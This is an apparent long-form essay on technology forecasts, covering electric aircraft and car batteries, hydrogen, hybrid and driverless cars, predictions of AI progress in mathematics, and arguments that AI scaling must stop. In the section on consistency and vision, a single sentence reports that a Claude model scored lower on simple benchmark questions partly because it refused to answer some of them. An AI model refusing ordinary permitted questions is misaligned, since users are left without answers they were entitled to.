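| New design built around the battery | 23 | 0.45 | 760 km | 1,090 km | 1,520 km |

With the same type of battery, the new design flies more than three times as far as the converted one. Better aerodynamics increase the range by a factor of 1.4, and the larger battery mass fraction increases it by a factor of 2.25. The battery mass fraction therefore decides the dispute, and it depends mainly on how light engineers can make the empty aircraft. If passengers and luggage take 12% of the take-off weight, a battery mass fraction of 0.45 leaves 43% for everything else.

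Existing aircraft support both sides. A regional turboprop's empty weight is nearly 60% of its maximum take-off weight, which leaves little room for batteries. But the Boeing 777-200LR, a jet built for very long flights, has an empty weight of only about 42% and can carry roughly its own empty weight in fuel. Wolleswinkel and colleagues can reasonably say that aircraft built to carry a lot of energy have proportionally lighter structures. The 777, however, burns most of that fuel before landing, and its maximum landing weight is about a third lower than its take-off weight. A battery aircraft needs wings and landing gear that can take its full weight at every landing.

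Weighing a finished airframe would settle this, and tests of a full-size wing and landing gear would give good evidence sooner. Developers would also have to show that a complete pack, with its cooling and fire protection, stores 360 Wh/kg and keeps most of that capacity through thousands of flights. Regulators would need to accept the fuel-burning generator as a reserve. Without it, even the new design would have only about 700 km of range left for the planned trip at 360 Wh/kg, before allowing for battery wear.

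A battery airliner would still be unsuitable for long flights. To cross the Atlantic, about 5,500 km, the new design would need a pack that stores roughly 1,800 Wh/kg, more than ten times what car packs store today. No known lithium-ion chemistry comes close, so the pessimists' case is much stronger for an ocean crossing than for a 500 km flight.

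## Promises of success that failed or came late

For most of the twentieth century, no battery on sale came close to what a long-range electric car needed, just as none today comes close to what an ocean-crossing airliner needs. Inventors, carmakers and newspapers still kept announcing that the right battery had arrived or soon would. A sceptic who said in 1920 or 1970 that it would not arrive in the next twenty years was right.

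### A century of promised batteries

Around 1900 the car industry expected steam, electric and gasoline vehicles all to have a place, according to the IEEE History Center's *The Rise and Fall of Early Electric Cars* (2025). Electric cars were quiet and needed no cranking, but their lead-acid batteries were heavy and wore out quickly. Thomas Edison set out to make a battery that was lighter, more dependable and up to three times as powerful. In 1903, after four years and thousands of tests, he announced that he had succeeded with nickel and iron electrodes.

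Owners of electric cars rushed to buy Edison's battery, but it often leaked and had trouble holding a charge, according to National MagLab's *Edison Battery*. Engineers found it lighter than lead-acid batteries but no better overall. Edison closed the factory and redesigned the battery with costlier materials. The new version was in mass production by 1910, when Ford's cheap Model T was already on sale. It was very reliable and became Edison's most profitable product, but its market was delivery vehicles, mining lamps, train lighting and submarines. The historian Gijs Mom, in *Inventing the Miracle Battery*, credits it with forcing the makers of lead batteries to build sturdier ones.

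A better battery might not have saved the electric car, since the electric self-starter had removed one of gasoline's worst drawbacks. Detroit Electric, the most prolific American maker, built 13,000 cars between 1907 and 1939. Ford's factories built that many Model Ts in two or three working days at their peak in the 1920s. Nickel-iron batteries never caught up. The experts in Argonne's survey expected them to store only 58 Wh/kg in 2020, enough for a 400 kg pack to move a car about 120 km.

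The Committee to Unleash Prosperity, an American free-market group that opposes electric-car mandates, has collected newspaper promises about electric cars from 1901 to 1980. They include a 1967 story about a lithium-powered car from American Motors and a 1979 story about a General Motors "breakthrough" that would make a 100-mile electric car practical. Neither car went on sale. The group uses the list to joke about electric cars in general, but it ends eleven years before the first lithium-ion cells, so it is evidence only about earlier batteries.

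Ford made one of the most specific promises in October 1966. It said its new battery would store 15 times as much energy as a lead-acid battery. The new battery had electrodes of molten sodium and molten sulfur, separated by a ceramic that let only sodium ions through. Time's *Back to the Electrics* reported that the battery was expected to put Ford in the electric-car business within ten years. Two prototypes under construction in England were meant to travel 150 miles at 40 mph.

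Ford's Comuta, which appeared in 1967, was a city car with four lead-acid batteries, a top speed of 25 mph and a range of 40 miles, according to the company's own history. Ford first put sodium-sulfur batteries into vehicles, about 100 Ecostar delivery vans, 27 years after the announcement, according to Forschungszentrum Jülich's *Fresh Opportunity for the Sodium–Sulfur Battery*. In 1994, after two fires, Ford grounded the 36 vans then on test, though a spokeswoman said the battery had too many advantages to abandon (Los Angeles Times' *Ford Sticks With Electric Car Battery Design Despite 2 Fires*). Ford later gave up the battery in favor of fuel cells.

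The main problems with the sodium-sulfur battery were heat and safety, not energy. By the range formula, a 300-pound pack needs only about 100 Wh/kg to take Time's 1,100-pound car 150 miles. Hardy's 1985 study projected 73 to 121 Wh/kg for sodium-sulfur, so the promised range was plausible, even though 15 times lead-acid would have meant more than 500 Wh/kg. But the battery had to stay at around 300°C, and its molten contents could explode if they broke through the ceramic and mixed. *Materials Research, Super Batteries, and the Technopolitics of Electric Automobility* (Eisler, 2017) argues that this kind of disappointment had a common cause. Materials researchers chose compounds for energy and power, which they could demonstrate quickly, and left safety and durability to whoever had to build the battery. Eisler also reports that Ford had no plans to commercialise sodium-sulfur in the late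 1960s, so the public promise may never have been a business plan.

(The work was not wasted. The government asked the physicist John Goodenough to evaluate Ford's battery, which helped draw him into the field, and he later helped to invent some of the main lithium-ion electrode materials.)

By 2000, a forecaster could have seen that lithium-ion was more promising than sodium-sulfur had been in 1966. Several competing companies were selling lithium-ion cells for phones and laptops, and prices were falling by about 10% a year. Car versions still wore out early and cost too much, but the basic cell worked. In 1966, Ford had only a miniature sodium-sulfur battery in a laboratory and no customers. The battery also had a problem with heat that every version of the design would share. The comparison is less helpful for earlier dates. In 1985 lithium-ion had no customers either, so a forecaster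 who looked only for products on sale would have missed it.

### Lithium-air

In 1966, soon after Ford's announcement, Resources for the Future's *The Electric Automobile* suggested that a lithium-air battery with 40 to 50 times the energy of lead-acid per kilogram might be available in the laboratory as early as 1970, and that another decade "might be a conservative estimate" for getting it into vehicles. In 2009, the National Research Council committee that expected battery prices to fall slowly reported that lithium-air could offer 5 to 10 times the energy density of lithium-ion, but that developers had yet to work out how to recharge it.

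The attraction is that the battery takes one of its ingredients from the air. Lithium metal at the negative electrode gives up ions, which cross the electrolyte and combine with oxygen on a porous carbon surface to form lithium peroxide:

2 Li + O₂ → Li₂O₂, at 2.96 volts

1,168 ampere-hours per kg of Li₂O₂ × 2.96 volts = about 3,460 Wh/kg

Enthusiasts often quote a figure near 12,000 Wh/kg for lithium-air batteries, which is close to gasoline but counts only the weight of the lithium. The battery gains weight as it discharges, and by the end the peroxide weighs 3.3 times as much as the lithium that went into it.

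Recharging has to split the peroxide back into lithium and oxygen, and this step has caused most of the trouble. IBM began a project in 2009 to build a battery with a 500-mile range. *An Electric Car Battery That Will Get You From Paris to Brussels*, a 2016 article in IEEE Spectrum by project leader Winfried Wilcke and a colleague, reports that the early cells released far less oxygen on charging than they had absorbed. Much of the oxygen was attacking the electrolyte and destroying the cells.

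Sandhiya and Elumalai (2025), in *Stability challenges in non-aqueous Li–O2 batteries and their protective strategies*, describe a trade-off in the choice of solvent. The cell's reaction produces lithium superoxide, an unstable intermediate. If the superoxide stays on the electrode, lithium peroxide forms a thin insulating film that soon blocks further reaction. Solvents that dissolve the superoxide prevent this film and give the cell more capacity, but the superoxide also attacks them more readily.

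The peroxide's poor conductivity also wastes energy. IBM's improved cells discharged at about 2.7 volts and needed up to 0.7 volts more to recharge, so they returned at best about 79% of the energy put in (2.7 / 3.4). During charging, lithium metal grows branching spikes that can short-circuit the cell. Water vapour and carbon dioxide in ordinary air also react with the lithium, so a car would have to clean its air or carry a tank of oxygen.

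The need for oxygen equipment may be the most damaging requirement. *Quantifying the promise of lithium–air batteries for electric vehicles* compared complete batteries using best-case values and found that this equipment cancelled lithium-air's advantage over other advanced lithium batteries. It rightly judged that improving lithium-ion could achieve most of the reductions in volume and cost at moderate risk. In 2014 the US government's battery research centre dropped lithium-air and Wilcke began to favour sodium-air, according to Quartz's *Two big labs step back from the most promising next-generation battery*.

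Wilcke had been careful about dates. In 2012 he hoped to have a prototype by the end of the next year, but said in Scientific American's *Second Wind* that production would come in 2020 at the earliest. He was still overconfident about the new battery, but his larger mistake was to forecast that lithium-ion would be inadequate. In 2016 he and his colleague wrote that a range of 800 km would take at least twice the energy density of lithium-ion cells, and that electric cars would stay mostly niche products without such a range at an affordable price. Six years later the Lucid Air had an official range of 520 miles (837 km) on lithium-ion, and buyers of ordinary electric cars were content with less than half of that. Others shared the mistake. *Quantifying the promise of 'beyond' Li–ion batteries* (Sapunkov, 2015) reported a "growing consensus" that gains in lithium-ion's specific energy might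 never be enough for a mass market.

Lithium-air has made real progress since. In 2023, researchers at Argonne and the Illinois Institute of Technology published a solid-electrolyte cell that lasted just over 1,000 cycles. Aerospace America reports that no comparable cell had passed 200 when the test began. The cell forms lithium oxide instead of lithium peroxide, which uses four electrons per oxygen molecule instead of two and raises the theoretical limit to about 5,200 Wh/kg. STLE's *Lithium-air battery* gives the cell's specific energy as about 685 Wh/kg, well below the 1,200 that news stories often quote. The lower figure is still 4.6 times the 150 Wh/kg that the National Research Council committee gave for lithium-ion cells in 2010, which nearly reaches the bottom of the promised range. But lithium-ion has also improved, and estimates for good cells in 2026 run from about 265 to 300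 Wh/kg, which reduces lithium-air's advantage to between 2.3 and 2.6 times.

It was also a single laboratory cell, and most research cells still run on pure oxygen. In 2026 the US agency ARPA-E listed a solid-state lithium-air battery for aircraft among its projects (ARPA-E's *JOULES 1K Phase 2 project descriptions* (2026)), and a start-up raised money to begin scaling up a lithium-air battery for drones and aircraft (Aviation Week's *Air Energy's Lithium-Air Battery Could Enable Bigger Electric Aircraft* (2026)). CATL, the world's largest battery maker, named lithium-air as its long-term direction, after sodium-ion and solid-state batteries (newmobility.news' *CATL's next battery shot* (2026)). Sixty years after the first forecasts, nobody sells a lithium-air car. The warning signs were plain enough in 2009, when lithium-ion already had a mass market and lithium-air had no rechargeable product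 and no electrolyte that could survive the battery's own reactions.

### Hydrogen cars

After the Ecostar, Ford turned to hydrogen fuel cells, which offered a long range and refuelling in minutes. Many people who doubted batteries trusted fuel cells. Most of the experts in Argonne's 1998 survey expected the best-selling hybrid of 2020 to have one. In January 2003 President George W. Bush said that the first car driven by a child born that day "could be powered by hydrogen". When California's regulator relaxed its battery-car rule that year, it offered carmakers an alternative path that called for 25,000 fuel-cell cars in 2012–2014. In 2008 the National Research Council estimated that, with strong government support, at most about 2 million fuel-cell cars could practicably be on American roads by 2020. The actual number was about 9,000.

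Carmakers solved much of the technical problem with hydrogen cars. Toyota's Mirai has an official range of up to 402 miles and takes about five minutes to fill. Yet buyers worldwide bought only about 13,000 hydrogen cars in 2024, compared with about 17 million battery-electric cars and plug-in hybrids.

Hydrogen itself is one reason. Using round figures for a car that runs on hydrogen made from electricity:

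0.70 (splitting water) × 0.90 (compression) × 0.55 (fuel cell) × 0.90 (motor) = 0.31

When hydrogen is made with electricity, about 31% of that electricity reaches the car's wheels, less than half the share for a battery car. Producers can make hydrogen more cheaply from natural gas, but drivers still have to find a station, and nearly all of America's stations are in California. The price in California reached about $36 per kilogram in 2023, or roughly $200 to fill a Toyota Mirai.

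The forecasters of 2003 had a reasonable case, since batteries were then expensive and short-lived. But fuel cells had only small markets, such as spacecraft and trial buses, to pay for their development. Hydrogen cars also needed a new network of stations that nobody would profit from building until there were plenty of cars, while the first battery cars could charge from existing sockets.

### The forecast that every car would be a hybrid

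Hybrids also fell far short of a forecast, though they had seemed much more likely to succeed. In 2008 IBM researchers asked 125 car-industry executives about the future, and predicted in their report that every new car in 2020 would be a hybrid. Vice's *Experts Predicted All Cars Would Be Hybrid by 2020* reports that hybrids made up about 3% of new cars sold in the United States in 2020, up from 2.4% in 2008.

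Hybrid technology worked, and Toyota sold 181,000 Priuses in 2007, up from 106,000 the year before. The executives misjudged what buyers would pay for. A hybrid cost at least $4,000 more than an ordinary car, and gasoline soon became cheaper. Carmakers found they could meet fuel-economy rules at lower cost with turbochargers, lighter materials and engines that switch off at a stop. Toyota also held so many hybrid patents that rivals had to pay for a licence or invent their own system.

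In 2008, hybrids were already on sale, but their NiMH batteries lacked the many competing suppliers that lithium-ion had, and the price of the packs had hardly changed since 2006. On a radio programme that year, Daniel Sperling, a transport researcher at the University of California, Davis, pointed out that hybrids had reached only about 2.5% of the market after eight years of sales. On the same programme, Tesla's technology chief, J.B. Straubel, said that plug-in cars could easily be "well over a quarter" of new American sales within ten years. Their share of American sales was under 2% in 2018, and their worldwide share reached a quarter in 2025.

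### Driverless cars

Driverless cars also arrived, but years after their makers promised them. In September 2012 Sergey Brin, a founder of Google, said you could "count on one hand" the years until ordinary people could experience one. In April 2019 Elon Musk, whose electric truck was also years late, said he felt "very confident" that Tesla would have robotaxis the following year.

| Promise | Outcome |
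|---|---|
| Google, 2012: rides for ordinary people within five years | Google's sister company Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020 |
| Ford, 2016: driverless cars in a high-volume ride service in 2021 | Argo AI, the venture developing the system, shut down in 2022 |
| Lyft, 2016: most of its rides in driverless cars within five years | Human drivers still gave nearly all of them in 2021 |
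| Tesla, 2019: over a million robotaxis in 2020 | First paid rides in June 2025, with an employee in the car |

Every design needed to cope with rare events, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light, without a human to take over. No product on sale had done this, and a good demonstration on ordinary streets was weak evidence that a car could. Even proving safety takes an enormous amount of driving. Americans suffer about 1.1 road deaths per 100 million miles. For 95% confidence that a driverless fleet is at least as safe, it would have to drive this far without a single death:

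miles needed = −ln(0.05) / (1.1 per 100 million) = about 270 million

Google's test cars had driven about 300,000 miles when Brin spoke. Comparing injury crashes takes fewer miles than comparing deaths, because injuries are far more common, but it still takes far more than 300,000.

Waymo passed 270 million driverless miles by June 2026. Over that distance, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to a Waymo analysis that Fortune reported in November. Waymo now provides more than half a million rides a week, which makes it a real transport service, though Lyft alone provided about 18 million a week in mid-2025.

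Driverless cars still mishandle some rare events. California barred Waymo's cars from freeways in November 2026, after several drove into a stretch closed for construction, and the company suspended freeway rides across the country. Sceptics in 2016 who said that driverless taxis would not be common by 2021 were right, but those who took the unsolved problem of rare events as proof that the taxis would never work were proved wrong within a few years.

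## Forecasts that AI could not do hard mathematics

AI solved hard mathematical problems years or even decades before most forecasters expected, whereas driverless cars arrived years after the dates their makers had promised. The mathematics forecasts are also easier to score, because many gave a number and a date, and a contest mark or a proof leaves less room for argument. Most forecasters gave AI a small chance of success by a certain date or put the date far off, and few said it would never succeed.

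Some of the forecasts concern benchmarks, which are sets of test problems that researchers use to compare AI systems. The MATH benchmark consists of school contest problems, and FrontierMath contains much harder problems written by mathematicians. Other forecasts concern the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, or the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes of $1 million each in 2000.

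| When and who | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021, paid forecasters | Best MATH score of 12.7% in June 2022 | 50.3% |
| August 2021, paid forecasters | Best MATH score of 52% in June 2025 | 94.8% by January 2025 |
| 2022, superforecasters | 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 | Gold level in July 2025 |
| 2022, domain experts | 8.6% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 | Gold level in July 2025 |
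| Autumn 2023, AI researchers | Even odds by 2050 that AI could solve a problem like the Millennium ones | Navier–Stokes problem solved in September 2026 |
| Late 2024, mood at FrontierMath's launch | No more than 5% on FrontierMath for years | 10 to 25% within months |
| Around the start of 2025, readers of an AI newsletter | 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| 2025, AI experts and superforecasters | About 20% chance that AI helps solve a Millennium problem by 2030 | Two solved by November 2026 |
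| Autumn 2026, superforecasters | 10% chance of another Millennium solution by the end of the year | Riemann hypothesis proved in November 2026 |

### Contest problems

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned the 2021 forecasts. His group had recently released the MATH benchmark, and the best AI system solved 6.9% of it. At least one person told the group that the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do. Steinhardt thought the score forecast for 2025 was surprisingly high, but AI nearly reached it in June 2022, three years early.

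The first forecast failed partly because of timing. The 50.3% result came out on the day the forecast fell due. A day earlier the record was about 7%, so 12.7% would have looked slightly too high. The new record came from a language model, a program trained to predict text, that Google had trained further on mathematical writing. Timing doesn't explain the failure of the forecast for 2025, because the record had already reached 69.6% by June 2023. The figure for January 2025 comes from a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021). Forecasters could learn quickly, though, as Steinhardt's July 2022 forecast for the following June showed when the result came in slightly below his median.

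The Olympiad forecasts come from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, some of them experts in the subjects covered and the rest superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. An event with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 tries, so the superforecasters could have been unlucky. But Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists three more benchmarks on which AI did better than they expected. They gave probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the scores that AI reached on MATH, on a broad set of exam questions and on a test of reading long texts. If the four outcomes were independent, the chance of all of them would be:

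0.023 × 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 = about 1 in 32,000

For the domain experts, the same calculation gives about 1 in 500. The outcomes weren't independent, since better language models contributed to all of them, so these odds make both groups' forecasts look worse than they were. Still, the experts were closer every time. The two groups were about equally accurate over the tournament's 38 settled questions, so the experts' advantage was specific to AI.

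### Open problems

An Olympiad problem has a known solution that a gifted teenager can find in an hour or two, but an open problem may have resisted every mathematician who tried it, and nobody knows in advance whether a proof is within reach. This helps to explain why AI researchers thought AI would take so long to solve one. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023, and about 250 answered each question about a particular task. They gave even odds that AI could solve a long-standing open problem within 27 years, the longest wait for any of the 39 tasks. They expected AI to prove theorems fit for top journals in 22 years and to wire a new house in 17.

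A pooled forecast allows some chance of a much earlier date, so one early success would not refute it. Solving two Millennium problems in just over three years is harder to reconcile with it. The survey's answers also depended heavily on wording. The researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, three years before the date for a single famous mathematics problem. The two dates don't strictly contradict each other, since a machine could surpass every mathematician and still fail on such a problem. But on the question about every task, people asked to name a year for a given probability gave even odds of this happening within 17 years, while those asked to name a probability for a given year gave even odds of it happening within 34.

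FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, appeared in late 2024, when the best AI systems solved about 2% of it. A mathematician who later wrote problems for it recalls in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that people thought it would be safe from AI for years. Around the same time, Epoch AI interviewed four mathematicians. Richard Borcherds, a Fields medallist, guessed that AI would overtake people at research in "about ten years or so". Terence Tao, another medallist, did not expect AI to do research unassisted within three to four years, though he thought full automation might be possible within a decade with an investment on the scale of the Manhattan Project. All four agreed that full automation was possible in principle.

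About eighteen months later, in May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie one unit apart. In July, Anthropic's Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. Even then, many of the more than 20 mathematicians interviewed for Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* were optimistic about their own work, and a fair number said AI had helped them only in limited ways.

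On 8 September OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the equations for flowing fluids can "blow up". It used 10,000 AI agents, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the company as saying that the agents took about 88 hours and the computer-checked version of the proof took another 17. Scientific American reports that this solves the problem as the Clay Institute wrote it, but that the method needs something that is absent from the problem as many experts imagine it. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result in November.

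On the same day, 20 November, Alpöge announced that he had worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about a function that helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines long in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs the next day. Alpöge's attempt at a human-readable version was more than 250,000 pages long, according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Mathematicians therefore know that the hypothesis is true but don't yet know whether the proof contains the new kind of mathematics that Tao and others thought it would need.

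P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, was still open in early December 2026.

Forecasts for open problems stayed too cautious even after these results began to appear. Williams reports that Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026, although one had already been solved that year. Some months before Alpöge's proof, when Claude made progress on a related problem, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* had called the hypothesis "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". That was a fair description of the week's news, but it didn't indicate how soon a proof would come.

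The terms of the question explain some of the forecasters' caution. In 2025 a panel of experts gave a median probability of 20.4% that AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially help to by 2030, and superforecasters gave 20.5%. But the question required recognition by the Clay Institute, which waits at least two years after publication. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster on the project, explains that this rule led him to put the chance for 2027 at only 2%. He gave 40% for 2030. He was influenced most by a remark in early 2025 from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company might be a year and a half from solving one. A different company solved one within a few months of the date Hassabis suggested, though a forecaster could easily have dismissed his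 remark as salesmanship.

The period covered by Tao's 2024 forecast ends in late 2027 at the earliest. OpenAI's mathematicians directed the agents that solved Navier–Stokes, and Alpöge worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis, so on a strict reading neither project was unassisted research. But agents needed only 88 hours to settle a famous problem, so the forecast looks likely to fail on any ordinary reading.

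### Arguments that language models could not reason

Many sceptics had reasons to think language models would stall. Tao's reason was that models did not learn from failure. They could suggest plausible strategies for a hard problem, but when one didn't work, they were bad at using the failure to choose the next. He partly blamed the available text, since mathematicians publish their best proofs and not the false starts that taught them what to try. Many specialised areas also had only about a dozen relevant papers to learn from.

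This was a good diagnosis of models that had learned mostly by imitating text. Reinforcement learning removed the need for people to supply the failed attempts. A model tries a problem many times, a program marks the results, and training makes the successful lines of reasoning more likely. The model therefore produces its own false starts and learns which ones to abandon. Epoch AI pointed out this possibility in the same article, citing OpenAI's o1, an early model of this kind. The mathematicians suggested using proof checkers to create more training material, as Google DeepMind had done with AlphaProof. Nobody yet knew whether these methods would be enough.

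The AI researcher Yann LeCun made a more mathematical argument in talks in 2023. A language model writes its answer one piece at a time. Suppose each piece has a small chance e of taking the answer off course, and that the model can never get back. Then:

chance that an answer of n pieces is correct = (1 − e)^n

If each piece of an answer independently has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, an answer of 1,000 pieces is correct 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 pieces is correct about once in 22,000 tries. On these assumptions, a long proof is practically impossible.

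LeCun's arithmetic is right, and models of the time did often go astray in long answers. But the conclusion depends on errors being permanent. Models that reason at length before answering can notice a mistake and go back. A proof checker helps further, because it rejects faulty attempts. If each attempt has a chance p of success, then:

chance of at least one success in N attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^N

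If its attempts are independent, a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has a 99% chance of at least one success in 5,000, and the checker identifies the success. Real attempts are less independent, since a model may repeat the same mistake. Even so, a checker makes a model useful even when it is nearly always wrong, provided someone can pay for enough attempts. In March 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, interviewing Tao on the Dwarkesh Podcast, compared this with the work of the astronomer Johannes Kepler, who spent years trying out relationships between planetary orbits and could test them against Tycho Brahe's observations. Patel thought language models could make discoveries in the same way wherever there were data to test their guesses.

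Another argument was that models match a question to similar ones in their training text and copy the steps. In 2024 Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple found that models did worse on school problems when only the numbers changed, and that adding an irrelevant clause cut their scores by up to 65%. They concluded that the models were not capable of genuine logical reasoning. The weakness was real, and traces of it remain, but it was evidence about particular models. Copying also can't explain the proof of an open problem, which has no known solution. Borcherds gave little weight to claims that AI would never really understand mathematics, because strong chess players had told him the same about chess computers decades earlier.

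### Consistency and vision

Caution about AI has held up better on some tasks that people find easy. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. The researchers asked each model every question six times, and from the results calculated how often it would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in all.

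The five best models answered 96% to 98% of single questions correctly but averaged only 85.8% on whole families. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on single questions and 92.4% on families. LeCun's formula would predict only 70% on families (0.978^16). The actual drop is smaller because this model mostly fails the same few questions every time. Other models are more erratic. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% on single questions and 63.0% on families, partly because it refused to answer some questions.

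These gaps matter to a user who needs the right answer every time, but they don't show that AI is worse than people at simple tasks. The researchers kept only questions that some model had already failed, so the failure rates are higher than they would be on simple questions in general. They also removed any question that more than one in four people got wrong, and the people they tested still answered only 90.8% of the remaining original questions correctly. The best models therefore did better than the average person on a single try, but nobody measured how consistent people would be over 16 answers.

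About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture, most often by misjudging a position or direction or miscounting objects. Another 8% came from missing a changed detail and answering the familiar version of a puzzle or accepting a false premise, much as Mirzadeh and colleagues would have expected. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses.

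Longer reasoning helps models much less with pictures than with symbols. When Kelly and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its family score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. If a model miscounts the mugs in a picture, any further reasoning uses the wrong number. The order of difficulty was nearly reversed for people. They did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always solved, and found it easy to count objects and read text in images, where models did badly. A forecaster who judges how hard a task is for AI by how hard it is for people can therefore either overestimate or underestimate the difficulty.

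### Where forecasters were too slow

Forecasters may have been too pessimistic about AI in general, or mainly about tasks where a computer can check the answer. They were not pessimistic about all technology, because in the same 2022 tournament they were too optimistic about green technology. Domain experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed.

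A later survey gives a more mixed picture of AI itself. Epoch AI scored the forecasts of 421 people, most of whom had heard of the survey through a newsletter on AI or its publisher's social media posts. They expected unusually fast progress, and half thought machines would do every task better than people by 2030.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
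|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity contest tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

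The respondents' FrontierMath forecast was almost exact, but many of them had a much better starting point because a new OpenAI model had raised the record to 24% around the time of the survey. They were too optimistic about AI's performance on software faults, which a computer can check by running tests. Their largest underestimate was of revenue, which depends on customers rather than a checking program. Automatic checking therefore can't explain every error. These surveys can't settle the matter either, because most of the AI forecasts with clear scores concern benchmarks that a computer can mark. There is far less evidence on how well people forecast AI's ability to manage a project or give good advice.

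Forecasts about physical work support the narrower explanation somewhat better. Mayland was well above the median on the Millennium problems, but he expected driverless taxis to provide only 2.2% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, against an expert median of 7.3%. He thought factories and regulators, neither of which a proof needs, would slow the taxis down.

Being able to check an answer does not make a task easy, however. The questions in *Humanity's First Exam* have definite answers, yet extra reasoning barely improves a model's visual perception. A proof of P versus NP could be checked like any other, but when OpenAI had its agents attempt every open Millennium problem in September 2026, they solved only Navier–Stokes. The forecasts were furthest off where a model could try many times, recognise a success and learn from it, and where a solution could be found in as many attempts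 as someone would pay for. Nobody could have measured that last condition for the Riemann hypothesis before November 2026, or can yet measure it for P versus NP.

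## Arguments that AI progress must stop

The sceptics about AI mathematics mostly gave a date or a probability. Others have argued that AI progress as a whole must stop, because chips, power and money will run out, because learning human-like intelligence is mathematically intractable, or because developers will run out of text to train on. Each argument starts from something true, but none has yet established a hard limit on what AI can do.

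### Chips, power and money

In December 2025, Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, published an essay called *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do anything a person can, and Dettmers's definition includes physical work.

He begins with the fact that a chip must move data to wherever it does the arithmetic. Smaller transistors make arithmetic much more efficient but help less with moving data, so memory now takes up almost all of a chip's area. A manufacturer could easily build a chip that does 10^19 operations a second, but nothing could supply it with data fast enough.

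By his account, GPUs, the chips that train most AI models, stopped improving in performance per dollar around 2018. Later gains came from changes that work only once, such as faster memory and storing each number in 16 bits, then 8, then 4. He expected better ways of linking chips together to run out in 2026 or 2027. This matters because steady progress takes exponentially growing resources. In rough form:

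ability = constant × log(spending × computation per dollar × efficiency of algorithms)

Ability rises by the same amount each year only if the product in brackets multiplies by a constant factor each year. Better GPUs used to supply part of that growth. Without them, spending has to grow faster, and Dettmers thought scaling had "maybe one, maybe two more years" left.

Dan Fu, who leads chip software work at Together AI, replied a week later. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument that large training runs use only about 20% of their chips' arithmetic capacity, and that finished models often use less than 10% when they answer questions. Fu added that the models of 2025 had been trained on old chips, so they did not yet show the effect of the newest clusters. The two men later debated their essays on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026).

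Fu is right that there is headroom, but it would not last long. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train the largest models has grown about fourfold a year. Raising utilisation from 20% to a perfect 100% would supply about 14 months of that growth. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated that ordinary silicon chips could become at most about 200 times more energy-efficient than those then on sale, which would supply less than four years of growth at the same rate. So Dettmers is right that physics will end the current rate of scaling fairly soon, unless companies keep building many more chips. But that limits how fast computation can grow, and it leaves open how much AI could do with the computation available.

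Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) examined power, chip production, data and delays in passing data between chips. It found that power was the tightest constraint, but concluded that by 2030 it would be feasible to do a training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations, roughly 10,000 times as large as the one for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

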